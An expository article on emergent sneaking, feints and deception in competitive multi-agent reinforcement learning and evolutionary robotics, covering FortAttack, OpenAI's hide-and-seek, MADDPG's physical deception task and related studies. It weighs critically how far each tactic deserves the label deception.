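# Emergent sneaking, feints and deception in multi-agent reinforcement learning: the attacker-guard game and hide-and-seek

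## Learning games between teams, and what counts as sneaking, feinting and deceiving

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, act in a shared environment and learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Two teams of agents that learn against each other sometimes develop tactics that no one programmed. In *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams*, Deka and Sycara (2020) trained five attackers to reach a fort that five guards defend with lasers, in a small simulated arena called FortAttack. At one stage of training, most of the attackers advanced on the right and drew the guards' fire, while one attacker held back on the left and then slipped into the fort, winning the game for its team. Deka and Sycara call this tactic deception. Whether the word fits depends on what the agents observe, how they learn and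 what they are rewarded for.

### The game

The usual mathematical model of such a contest is the Markov game, or stochastic game. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought it into reinforcement learning because the existing theory covered a single learner, for which any other agent could only be a part of the environment with fixed behaviour. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, whose simulator FortAttack extends, define a game for $N$ agents by these parts:

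- A set of states $\mathcal{S}$. In FortAttack a state covers the position, orientation and velocity of every agent.
- A set of actions $\mathcal{A}_i$ for each agent $i$. The eight actions in *Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022), a later study of the same game, are doing nothing, moving in one of four directions, turning either way, and shooting.
- A set of observations $\mathcal{O}_i$ for each agent, which may contain less than the full state.
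- A transition function $\mathcal{T}$, which gives the next state from the current state and the actions of all agents together, often with an element of chance.
- A reward function $r_i$ for each agent.

At every step each agent receives its observation and draws an action from its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$, the learned rule that turns what the agent observes into probabilities over its actions. Training aims at the largest expected value of the discounted return

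$$R_i=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_i^t .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, normally a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Littman notes that one can also read it as the probability that the game continues after the current move. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) used $\gamma = 0.995$ for simulated wrestlers and penalty-takers. At that value, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 61 percent as much as an immediate one. Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of reaching the fort if it charges at once. Other rewards aside, it does better to wait a hundred steps if waiting raises that chance above roughly one in six. Maximizing discounted reward can therefore be enough to produce patience like the lone attacker's.

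Games differ in how much the agents observe, which matters for the question of deception. Every agent in FortAttack observes every other agent at all times, so the waiting attacker is never hidden from the guards. In the hide-and-seek game from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), an agent's policy receives no information about objects and agents outside its line of sight or outside a 135-degree cone in front of it.

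Markov games also differ from single-agent problems in that the best policy may have to be random. A lone learner in a fixed environment always has a best policy that picks one definite action in each situation, but an opponent can exploit predictable play, as in rock-paper-scissors. Littman's example was two-player football on a grid of four by five squares. In some positions a defender can block any fixed choice by the attacker forever, and only a random choice between standing still and stepping aside guarantees an opening. Littman also took policies from ordinary Q-learning, which settles on one action per situation, froze them and trained a challenger against each. The frozen policies won none of their games. Unpredictability is therefore useful in itself, and an agent that varies its moves isn't necessarily deceiving anyone.

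### How a policy improves

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agents play a batch of games with the current network, whose parameters are $\theta$. For every action in the batch the algorithm then estimates an advantage $\hat{A}_t$, meaning how much better the action turned out than the average prospects in that situation. A second learned function, the value function or critic, supplies the estimate of those prospects. With $n$ actions in the batch, the update follows the direction

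$$\hat{g}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t),$$

which raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

It would be economical to take many update steps on the same batch, but this often changes the policy so far that performance collapses. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a remedy, known as PPO, that both the FortAttack and the hide-and-seek researchers adopted. PPO compares the new policy $\pi_\theta$ with the policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that collected the data, through the ratio $\rho_t(\theta)=\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid o_t)$, and maximises an average over the batch, written $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$:

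$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right].$$

Suppose the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.10, and $\epsilon = 0.2$. If the action went better than expected, the objective rewards raising its probability only up to 0.12. If it went worse, the objective rewards lowering it only down to 0.08. The minimum in the formula makes the clipping one-sided, so when an update has moved a probability the wrong way, the loss still counts in full and the optimiser can correct it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that clipping limits the incentive to change the policy but puts no hard bound on the change itself. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1,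 Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty.

No term in this objective refers to what an opponent sees, expects or believes. If an attacker happens to idle on the left in a few games and then reaches the fort, the update makes idling there more likely. Over many batches, this can become a habit that looks planned to a human viewer.

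### One network for a whole team

Deka and Sycara gave each team a single network, which is called parameter sharing, so teammates differ only in what they observe. The textbook by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lists two benefits of this: the number of parameters stays the same however many agents play, and every update draws on the whole team's experience. But a shared policy can fail when teammates need to behave differently. In the book's example, two agents must go to different landmarks, and each observes only its own position relative to them. One shared policy cannot reliably send the agents to different places. Adding each agent's number to its observation may help, although a network can still lack the capacity for several distinct behaviours.

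FortAttack largely avoids this difficulty because each attacker observes its own position and those of all the other agents. A single rule such as "the attacker farthest from the rest waits" would make one attacker wait while the others advance, even though they all use the same network. Which attacker waits would then depend on their starting positions. This rule is only an illustration; nobody has extracted it from the trained policy. Emergent tactics do not appear to require a shared network. Baker and colleagues found that hide-and-seek agents with separate networks went through the same stages of strategy, but needed more experience.

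Training can also use information that the agents lack when they play. In hide-and-seek, the value function, which is needed only during training, receives the full state, including objects the agent cannot see, while the policy acts on the agent's own observations and memory. Researchers call this arrangement centralized training with decentralized execution. Deka and Sycara also apply this term to their method, in which teammates' experience trains one shared set of parameters and each agent runs its own copy during play, without a central controller.

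### A task that changes under each learner

Albrecht and colleagues point out that "self-play" can mean either that all agents use the same learning algorithm or that a policy trains directly against copies of itself. Here the term is used more broadly, for training an agent against current or earlier versions of itself or of its learning opponents. In FortAttack, both teams play a fixed number of steps with their current policies, and PPO then updates each team separately. Deka and Sycara call the procedure "inspired by self play". Attackers and guards have different jobs and separate networks, so neither team plays against a copy of itself.

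For each learner this creates a moving target. Write $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except agent $i$. In a game like FortAttack, agent $i$ then faces an environment with the dynamics

$$P(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j(a_j\mid o_j).$$

The rules $\mathcal{T}$ never change, but each update to another agent's policy $\pi_j$ changes the left-hand side. A dash along the edge of the arena that succeeds against guards bunched in the middle will fail once the guards learn to spread out. This problem, called non-stationarity, removes the usual mathematical guarantees that learning will converge. PPO is somewhat less affected than methods that learn from a large store of old games, because it trains on new games against the opponents' current policies.

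Coordination within a team also makes learning harder, because each agent's reward depends on its teammates' actions as well as its own. Lowe and colleagues illustrate this with $N$ agents who each choose between two actions and earn a reward only when they all choose the same one. The chance that a gradient estimate from a single sample points in the right direction shrinks in proportion to $0.5^N$. We should therefore not expect attackers to learn a tactic that needs several of them to play different parts at the same moment from only a handful of games.

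The choice of opponents also affects training. When Bansal and colleagues always trained agents against the newest version of their opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other could not recover. Drawing opponents at random from older versions gave steadier training and more robust policies.

The same instability can also drive learning. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, begin with a person who places black stones alone on a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible. Once the person learns to line the edge, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the puzzle into Go. When one player changes strategy, the other's best response changes too, where a best response is the policy that does best against one fixed opponent policy. The second player learns the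 new best response, which gives the first player a new problem. Leibo and colleagues call this sequence of self-generated challenges an autocurriculum. It does not always lead to improvement, and in a game like rock-paper-scissors the same challenges can repeat endlessly.

### Four tactics that are easy to confuse

Sneaking means reaching a goal by a route or at a moment that the defence leaves uncovered, whether or not the attackers caused the gap. Later researchers reused checkpoints of the FortAttack policies, which are copies saved at particular moments of training. According to *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020), the attackers from the checkpoint called "Sneak" spread out across the whole arena, which makes it more likely that one of them finds an open space in the line of guards.

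In a diversion, some agents draw the defenders' response while another goes for the goal. The opening scene is an example from the arena, according to Deka and Sycara, who say that the guards began to shoot at the attackers on the right and this took their attention off the one on the left. A diversion differs from sneaking in that the attackers on the right must cause the guards to leave the left side open. If the guards would have left it open anyway, the lone attacker only found a gap. Watching a successful game cannot settle which happened. One would have to replay the situation without the attackers on the right and see whether the guards cover the left. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* describes the same checkpoint more modestly. It mentions a split attack, in which one attacker tries to get past from the other side when most come from the right, and makes no claim about the guards' attention.

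A feint is the start of an action that provokes a response and is then dropped for a different action. For example, an attacker might accelerate to the right until the guards shift towards it, then turn and run left. One agent can feint alone, whereas a diversion needs at least two. An attacker that keeps charging on the right until a laser hits it has not feinted, even if its charge helped the team, because it never changed course. Bansal and colleagues list "fooling opponents" among the skills of their one-on-one fighters and footballers, which is closer to a feint than anything in the FortAttack scene.

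Deception here means causing another agent to act on a false picture of the situation; stricter definitions also require belief or intention. A clear case would need guards with limited sight. Suppose they could see only the area near the fort, and four attackers showed themselves on the right, withdrew out of view and crossed to the left. If the guards kept covering the right, they would be acting on a picture that was no longer true, and the attackers' display would have caused it. This manoeuvre would also be a feint, so the labels can overlap. The actual FortAttack scene is harder to classify, because the guards' observations included the lone attacker's true position throughout, and they may have responded badly to a correct picture.

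### What "emergent" rules out

Researchers call these tactics emergent when they arise in training without being scripted or directly rewarded. Hide-and-seek is a clear example because the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, although no agent is rewarded for touching a box. The hiders receive +1 at each step when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker sees any of them. The seekers receive the opposite, and the only other reward is a penalty for straying too far from the play area.

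Other behaviours, such as touching the ball in Bansal and colleagues' penalty shoot-out, fail the test because the designers rewarded them directly. A successful defender earned an extra 500 points for having touched the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end, because the researchers found that these bonuses made the defending look more realistic. The same study used a shaping reward, a small bonus for intermediate steps such as walking forward, but faded it out after the first 10 to 15 percent of training. The shaping reward had no term for many of the more complex skills that appeared.

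Designers can still influence emergent behaviour through the rewards they choose. FortAttack gives an attacker a small reward for moving closer to the fort and a small penalty for moving away. It also penalises attackers more heavily than guards for a missed shot. Deka and Sycara introduced that asymmetry because the attackers otherwise always won, and they add that real attackers would prefer to sneak in without revealing themselves by shooting. The rewards therefore favour approaching without shooting. They do not favour the lone attacker's wait, since an attacker earns nothing for progress while it stands still, and nothing in the reward table directly rewards a team for splitting up.

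## Before 2019: coevolved creatures, hidden targets and sidestepping wrestlers

Competition was producing unscripted tactics long before FortAttack, at first through artificial evolution rather than reinforcement learning. An evolutionary program tests a whole population of candidates, discards the weaker ones and replaces them with randomly altered copies and crossings of the survivors. Sims, in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, shows on video the results of such experiments from 1994, among them creatures that compete for control of a green cube. Their block-like bodies evolved together with the circuits that moved them. Each contest lasted eight simulated seconds, with the cube in the middle and one creature on either side. If the creatures finished at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from the cube, the first one scored

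$$f_1 = 1+\frac{d_2-d_1}{d_1+d_2}.$$

A creature could therefore gain by getting close to the cube or by keeping its rival away, and creatures evolved to do both. Some pinned or pushed the opponent, some covered the cube, and others batted it aside and followed it. In some runs, two competing populations repeatedly overtook each other with new counter-strategies. But most creatures moved the same way whatever the opponent did, so they adapted between generations rather than during a contest. A feint would not have worked on them because it depends on the opponent responding.

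### Hidden food and false trails

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, evolved simulated robots that responded to one another. Ten robots at a time searched an arena three metres square for food. The food and a source of poison gave off the same red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. It gained a point for each time step near the food and lost one for each near the poison. Every robot could switch on a blue light that the others could see. Only eight of the ten could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food reduced its own chance of feeding.

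Even when the robots flashed their lights at random, they gave the food away, because those that had found it stayed there and the light became concentrated around them. To measure this, Mitri and colleagues ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by how much blue light each contained. They then recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on. From these four shares, $p_1$ to $p_4$, they computed

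$$I = 1-\frac{-\sum_{q=1}^{4}p_q\ln p_q}{\ln 4},$$

which is 0 when the light carries no information about the direction of the food and 1 when it makes that direction fully predictable.

When the robots' use of the light could also evolve, $I$ rose to 0.12 by generation 16 and then fell steeply, as robots stopped lighting up near the food. In the last ten of 500 generations, 61.5 percent of the robots never lit up there. But $I$ did not fall to zero, and on average the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weaker selection pressure. Once the light carries little information, other robots follow it less, so a robot that still lights up near the food loses little.

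These robots withheld a true signal but did not send a false one. Mitri and colleagues write of concealing and suppressing information, while press coverage such as National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* called this deception. That word better fits an earlier experiment by Floreano and others. Wagner and Arkin (2011) recount in *Acting Deceptively* that robots in genetically mixed colonies evolved to signal that they were near food when they were not.

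Wagner and Arkin programmed deception into a robot directly. Its software first checks that the robot's outcome depends heavily on what the other party does and that their interests conflict. If so, it uses a model of the other party to choose a false signal. In the test, a hiding robot could go to one of three places, and it usually knocked over some coloured markers on the way. It first made ten trips to each place and recorded which markers were still standing. From these records it calculated that if only the red marker was down, there was a 94 percent probability that the hider had gone to the centre. To hide on the left, it could therefore set off towards the centre, knock over the red marker and then turn away. This is a feint in the sense used here, although the seeker responds only later, when it looks at the markers.

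The seeker searched the wrong place in 15 of 20 trials. A seeker that picked one of the three places at random would have about a 30 percent chance of failing at least that often, so the robot trials alone are weak evidence that the false trail fooled the seeker. A larger set of simulations gives better support. In those, the hider escaped 78 percent of the time with no information about the seeker's sensors and 95 percent of the time with full information.

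In the simulations, neither side learned from one encounter to the next. Wagner and Arkin wanted to avoid a competition between learning algorithms, and they left open how a robot might learn to deceive. Later researchers set up such competitions.

### The physical deception task

Lowe and colleagues ran their experiments in the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, the simple two-dimensional simulator that FortAttack later extended. Their "physical deception" task has $N$ agents and $N$ landmarks, one of which is the target. The agents know which landmark is the target, but a lone adversary has to infer it from how they move. The task is still available as the Farama Foundation's benchmark *Simple Adversary*, where all agents observe the positions of the landmarks and of each other. With two landmarks, each cooperating agent observes ten numbers and the adversary observes eight, a difference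 just large enough to hold the target's two coordinates.

Write $g$ for the position of the target, $x_i$ for the position of agent $i$ and $y$ for that of the adversary. Apart from details of scaling, the rewards have this form:

$$r_{\text{team}}=-\min_i\lVert x_i-g\rVert+\lVert y-g\rVert,\qquad r_{\text{adv}}=-\lVert y-g\rVert .$$

The team wants one agent close to the target and the adversary far from it. If every agent heads straight for the target, the adversary only has to follow them. If they all stay away, they reveal nothing but lose the reward for reaching it. Covering every landmark avoids this choice, because only the agent nearest to the target counts. One agent can stand on the target while the others occupy the decoys. If the team's movements look the same whichever landmark is the target, then by Bayes' rule the adversary can do no better than its initial guess:

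$$P(g=k\mid \text{movements})=\frac{1}{N}\quad\text{for every landmark } k.$$

This condition is hard to meet because an agent that moves slightly faster towards the real target than its teammates move towards the decoys reveals some information about which target is real.

Lowe and colleagues compared their learning method, MADDPG, with DDPG, an existing method that trains each agent separately. The table shows how often each side came within a small distance of the target.

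| Method of the agents | Method of the adversary | Agents succeed, $N=2$ | Adversary succeeds, $N=2$ | Agents succeed, $N=4$ | Adversary succeeds, $N=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% | 39.2% | 81.5% | 28.3% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% | 16.4% | 69.6% | 19.8% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% | 59.0% | 35.7% | 32.1% |
| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% | 38.6% | 18.4% | 35.8% |

An adversary that walks to a random landmark would succeed 50 percent of the time with two landmarks and 25 percent with four. A MADDPG adversary did better than chance against DDPG agents. This fits the play Lowe and colleagues observed, in which one DDPG agent went greedily for the target with the adversary behind it, while the other wandered off. Against MADDPG agents, a MADDPG adversary succeeded only 39.2 percent of the time with two landmarks and stayed close to chance with four.

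An adversary can reach the target less often than chance without being lured to the wrong landmark. Suppose it has no idea which of two landmarks is the target, and its reward falls in proportion to its distance from the target. Every point on the line between the landmarks then has the same expected reward, so the adversary can stop halfway, which counts as a failure. This is a simpler explanation for a rate below chance than successful deception. The 16.4 percent for the DDPG adversary is even less informative about the agents' skill, since similarly trained agents held a better adversary only to 39.2 percent. Wagner and Arkin had warned that a high success rate for deception may reflect a weak victim rather than a good deception.

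The figures also don't show how completely the agents covered the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues write that, with two landmarks, MADDPG agents covered both around 94 percent of the time. But the matching figure in their results table, 94.4 percent, is how often the agents reached the target, which one agent can do alone.

The agents' tactic is closer to the robots' concealment of food than to laying a false trail. The agents kept the adversary uncertain, but the results don't show that they misled it. The tactic is only partly emergent. No one scripted the spreading out, but the team is rewarded directly for keeping the adversary away from the target.

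A follow-up comes closer to deception in the sense used here, because the agents' behaviour did lead the adversary to a wrong choice. In *Learning Complex Multi-Agent Policies in Presence of an Adversary*, Ghiya and Sycara (2020) first rewarded agents only for how far the adversary stayed from the target, and the agents did not settle on any reasonable behaviour. They then trained the agents to cover all the landmarks before gradually mixing in the reward for deception. The agent responsible for the target learned to stay slightly off it. The adversary followed a fixed rule and moved to the landmark with the closest agent, so a small gap at the target could send it to a decoy, and it could not learn to allow for the gap. With two agents, raising the weight on deception from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced the average number of times the adversary chose the target from 19.8 to 11.6, although the results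 varied widely. The higher weight also made the agents cover the landmarks less closely.

### A critic that receives everyone's actions

MADDPG differs from DDPG mainly in its critic, the learned function that scores actions during training. Under DDPG, each agent's critic receives only that agent's own observation and action. If an agent correctly occupies a decoy while its teammate strays from the target, the team's reward drops, and the first agent's critic may score its correct action lower. Lowe and colleagues suspect that this lack of a consistent signal is a main reason the older methods fail.

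In MADDPG, agent $i$ has a critic $Q_i(\mathbf{x},a_1,\ldots,a_N)$ that receives the actions of all agents as well as information about the state, $\mathbf{x}$, which can simply be everyone's observations. The agents play and store each step in a memory. For a stored step that leads to $\mathbf{x}'$, the critic learns to predict

$$y=r_i+\gamma\,\bar{Q}_i(\mathbf{x}',a'_1,\ldots,a'_N),\qquad a'_j=\bar{\mu}_j(o'_j).$$

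The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which make the learning steadier. The policy $\mu_i$ chooses an action from the agent's own observation, and its parameters $\theta_i$ move in the direction that raises the critic's score:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\,\nabla_{a_i}Q_i(\mathbf{x},a_1,\ldots,a_N)\Big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\right].$$

This deals with part of the moving-target problem. The result of a given set of actions in a given state depends only on the rules of the world, even if the policies that chose those actions have changed. Each agent has its own critic, so the method also works when the agents' rewards conflict. As in hide-and-seek, the critic is needed only during training, so the adversary's critic can receive the target's position even though its policy does not.

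A policy trained with a better critic can still specialise in one particular opponent. To counter this, Lowe and colleagues proposed policy ensembles. Each agent has several sub-policies and picks one at random for each game, so its opponents have to cope with all of them. In physical deception with two agents, an adversary with a single policy spent an average of 4.25 frames at the target against agents with a single policy. An adversary with an ensemble spent 5.55 frames there against such agents, and 4.44 against agents with ensembles. The single-policy agents' success at hiding the target therefore seems to have depended partly on facing a narrowly trained adversary.

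### Wrestlers, blockers and penalty-takers

Bansal and colleagues moved the competition into three dimensions, where agents also had to learn to control a body. One body was a four-legged "ant" and the other a humanoid with 17 powered joints. They did without a central critic and used PPO with very large batches, 409,600 samples per iteration, partly to average out the noise. A win usually earned +1000 and a loss −1000, with exceptions in each of the four contests:

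- In Run to Goal, two agents start face to face and race to opposite sides. If neither arrives, both get −1000.
- In You Shall Not Pass, one agent tries to get past a blocker. A blocker that stops the runner but ends up on the ground gets 0.
- In Sumo, each agent tries to knock the other down or push it out of a round ring. A draw costs both 1000, as much as a defeat.
- In Kick and Defend, one agent takes a penalty kick and the other guards the goal. The defender loses 1000 for leaving its area.

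A humanoid that cannot yet stand will almost never win by accident, so at first these rewards would teach it nothing. The temporary shaping reward $s_t$, which Bansal and colleagues call an exploration reward, bridges this gap. They combined it with the result $R$ of the contest, which arrives only at the final step $T$:

$$r_t=\alpha_t s_t+(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbf{1}[t=T]\,R .$$

The weight $\alpha_t$ fell steadily to zero over 500 iterations, or 1,000 in Kick and Defend. Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that kept the exploration reward throughout, and these lost clearly to the agents whose reward was phased out. With the reward kept, Sumo agents only stood and moved towards the centre, and the kicker carried the ball along instead of kicking it. The more complex skills therefore came mostly from competition, not from the exploration reward.

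Bansal and colleagues also tested how old the opponents in training should be. At iteration $v$, an agent met an opponent picked uniformly at random from the versions saved between iterations $\delta v$ and $v$. With $\delta=1$ it always met the newest version, and with $\delta=0$ it could meet any version saved so far. They then had Sumo agents trained with different values of $\delta$ fight each other. The table gives their average results; the remaining fights were draws.

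| Opponents in training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only ($\delta=1$) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Last fifth of training ($\delta=0.8$) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Last half ($\delta=0.5$) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| All of training ($\delta=0$) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against only the newest opponent gave the lowest win rate for both bodies. An agent that meets a single opponent can adapt to that opponent's current habits and forget how to beat earlier ones. Facing older versions makes it practise against those earlier strategies again. How old the opponents should be depends on the body. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a useful opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing. A sidestep works against a wrestler that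 charges but not against one that waits, so an agent is probably more likely to keep the sidestep if it continues to meet chargers.

In one Sumo run, one agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to sidestep at the edge of the ring. The reward had no term for dodging, and the exploration reward even discouraged standing at the edge, because it subtracted an agent's distance from the centre. The sidestep is therefore a convincing case of an emergent tactic, but it is less certain that it was a trick. Bansal and colleagues write that the agent "tried to fool" its opponent, but a well-timed dodge also works against an attacker that sees everything correctly and can't stop. Showing that the agent used itself as bait would require evidence that it went to the edge more often against opponents that charge.

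The penalty kicks are a better candidate for a feint. Close to the ball, the kicker moved quickly left and right. The defender had learned to move in response to the kicker's motion, so the kicker could exploit that response. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, the company's announcement of the work, lists "faking" among the skills that the agents discovered. But the evidence for both tricks is what the researchers saw in play and showed on video. They measured win rates and, in a separate test, how long a Sumo agent stayed upright in simulated wind. They did not report how often the defender moved the wrong way, or whether the kicker scored less often without its side-to-side movement. The movement could have been a feint, or just how an unsteady humanoid lined up its kick.

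## 2019: hide-and-seek and its six stages

Baker and colleagues gave their agents objects to carry, climb and lock in place, whereas Bansal and colleagues' wrestlers and penalty-takers could use little more than their own bodies. The reward covered only hiding and finding, but the agents went through six stages of strategy, most of them a response to the stage before. The evidence for these strategies is also better than for the wrestler's sidestep, because the researchers recorded how the agents handled the objects throughout training.

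### The arena and the agents

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers, among walls and rooms whose layout changes from game to game. The arena also contains two ramps and three to nine boxes, some long enough to serve as a wall. An agent moves by applying a force to itself. It can also turn, grab an object and take it along, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so a team can use locked boxes as barriers that its opponents can't move.

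A game, or episode, lasts 240 time steps. During the first 40 percent, which is 96 steps, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns anything. After that, the team rewards of +1 and −1 apply at every step. If the seekers have at least one hider in view for $k$ of the remaining 144 steps, the totals are

$$R_{\text{hiders}}=144-2k,\qquad R_{\text{seekers}}=2k-144,$$

leaving aside the penalty for straying from the play area. A single exposed hider costs the whole team, so hiders have a reason to protect each other. Moving boxes during the preparation phase earns them nothing at the time, but a shelter that holds for the rest of the game brings in the full 144 points.

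Because the policy receives only what is in view, the number of objects and agents it has to process keeps changing. To cope with this, Baker and colleagues described each box, ramp and agent by a separate vector and combined these vectors through attention, the mechanism that language models use to relate words to one another. In its basic form, attention computes for each entity $i$ a weighted average over all entities $j$:

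$$h_i=\sum_j w_{ij}v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{m_j\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l m_l\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}.$$

The network derives the vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$ from each entity's description, and $d$ is the length of $q$ and $k$. The weight $w_{ij}$ is large when entity $j$ matters for interpreting entity $i$. The mask $m_j$ is 1 if the agent can see entity $j$ and 0 otherwise, so a box behind a wall has no influence on the result. A recurrent memory then lets the agent keep track of things it saw earlier.

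A single policy network plays both roles, so the policy trains directly against copies of itself.

### From running to surfing

At first the seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to run. Running is a poor way to stay out of sight for 144 steps, especially when the whole team loses the reward if one hider is seen. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build shelters during the preparation phase. They pushed boxes together or against existing walls, locked them in place and stayed inside.

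Chasing was almost useless against a closed fort, so the seekers now had a reason to use the ramps. They needed another 75 million episodes to learn to bring a ramp to the wall of the fort, climb it and jump in. The delay is understandable because a seeker has to find a ramp, move it to the right place, line it up and climb it before its reward changes at all, and random movements rarely produce all of this in one game.

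The hiders learned to counter the ramps after only about 10 million more episodes. Before the seekers could move, the hiders took the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from where they would build, and locked them there. They could already carry and lock boxes, which probably made this step easier to learn than climbing was for the seekers.

Baker and colleagues had expected the contest to end at this fourth stage. But after about 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to bring an unlocked box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride it to the fort while holding on to it. From the top of the box they could get over the wall. This stage is called box surfing. The hiders then learned to lock every box during the preparation phase, including those they did not need for the fort, which left the seekers no box to surf on.

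By these rounded figures, the first four stages took about 110 million episodes and the fifth took another 270 million. Someone who stopped the experiment after 200 million episodes would have seen a stable outcome and could reasonably have concluded that ramp defence was the final stage.

The order of the stages suggests that each responds to the one before, since climbing into a fort is useless until somebody builds one. But the order alone doesn't rule out that agents with enough practice would use boxes and ramps anyway. OpenAI also trained agents without opponents, using count-based exploration, in which an agent earns a bonus for reaching states it has seldom visited. OpenAI reports that these agents moved objects without any evident purpose, and that their interactions with objects became less meaningful as the researchers included more information in the state. Practice with objects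 was therefore not enough to produce shelters. The comparison is weaker evidence about the later stages. To test whether forts caused the seekers to learn climbing, one could stop the hiders' learning before they build and continue to train the seekers.

### What the fourth stage cost

With the default settings, Baker and colleagues needed 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp defence. This total is somewhat higher than the sum of the rounded milestones, perhaps because a tactic appears in some games well before it becomes the norm. At 240 steps each, the episodes amount to 31.7 billion frames, which the system processed in 34 hours, or roughly 260,000 frames per second. At the same episode length, the 380 million episodes before box surfing amount to about 91 billion frames. FortAttack produced its tactics with far less computing power.

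Training is this demanding largely because of the batch size, the amount of experience that goes into each update. The default batch contained 64,000 short sequences of ten steps each. Doubling or halving it made little difference to the number of episodes needed, although training took much less time with larger batches. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000 sequences, training never reached ramp defence in the number of episodes allowed. A small batch gives a noisier estimate of how to change the policy. If only a few games in a batch contain a successful climb, or a ramp locked in time to prevent one, chance events in the other games can easily outweigh them.

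Competition alone was not enough to produce all six stages; the games also had to vary. In the full version, Baker and colleagues varied the team sizes, objects, rooms and starting positions. As they removed this randomization step by step, the number of stages fell from six to two. A plausible reason is that a team in a fixed arena can memorise one sequence of movements, while a team in a changing arena has to learn what boxes and ramps are useful for.

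In a further experiment, the value function received only what the agent itself could observe, and training got no further than the third stage, ramp use. The policy has the same inputs in both versions, so the difference must come from how well training assigns credit. Suppose a hider sits behind a box while a seeker brings up a ramp on the other side. The hider observes the same things as if the seeker were far away, but its prospects are much worse. A value function limited to the hider's view has to give both situations the same value. When the seeker arrives, the outcome is worse than predicted, and the update may penalise whatever the hider was doing just before, even though the actual mistake was leaving the ramp unlocked, perhaps a hundred steps earlier.

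### Measuring progress when one side's gain is the other's loss

OpenAI warns that reward alone may not show whether the agents in such a game are improving evenly or have stagnated. If the seekers have a hider in view for 72 of the 144 steps, for example, both teams score zero, whether they are beginners running around an open arena or experts fighting over ramps and boxes. Rating systems such as Elo can show that a new policy beats an old one, but not whether it wins through a new tactic or by executing an old one better.

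Baker and colleagues tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps, and how many of each they had locked by the end of the preparation phase and by the end of the game. When the hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked boxes much more often during preparation. Researchers can recognise ramp defence by the number of ramps locked before the seekers start to move. These counts give the stages a firmer basis than selected videos and let researchers compare separate training runs. However, as OpenAI points out, the distance a box travelled does not show its direction. A hider that drags a box into a doorway and one that drags it aimlessly around the room can produce the same figure. Researchers also have to know which objects to count, and nobody would have thought to count surfed boxes before seeing agents surf on them.

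As an alternative, the researchers proposed testing the agents on other tasks. They continued training the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks in a similar world, and compared them with agents previously trained by count-based exploration and agents that started from random network weights.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Stay in place and report how many objects moved to the left or right | Slightly worse than exploration training |
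| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order that it has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | Same final score as a random start, but slower learning |

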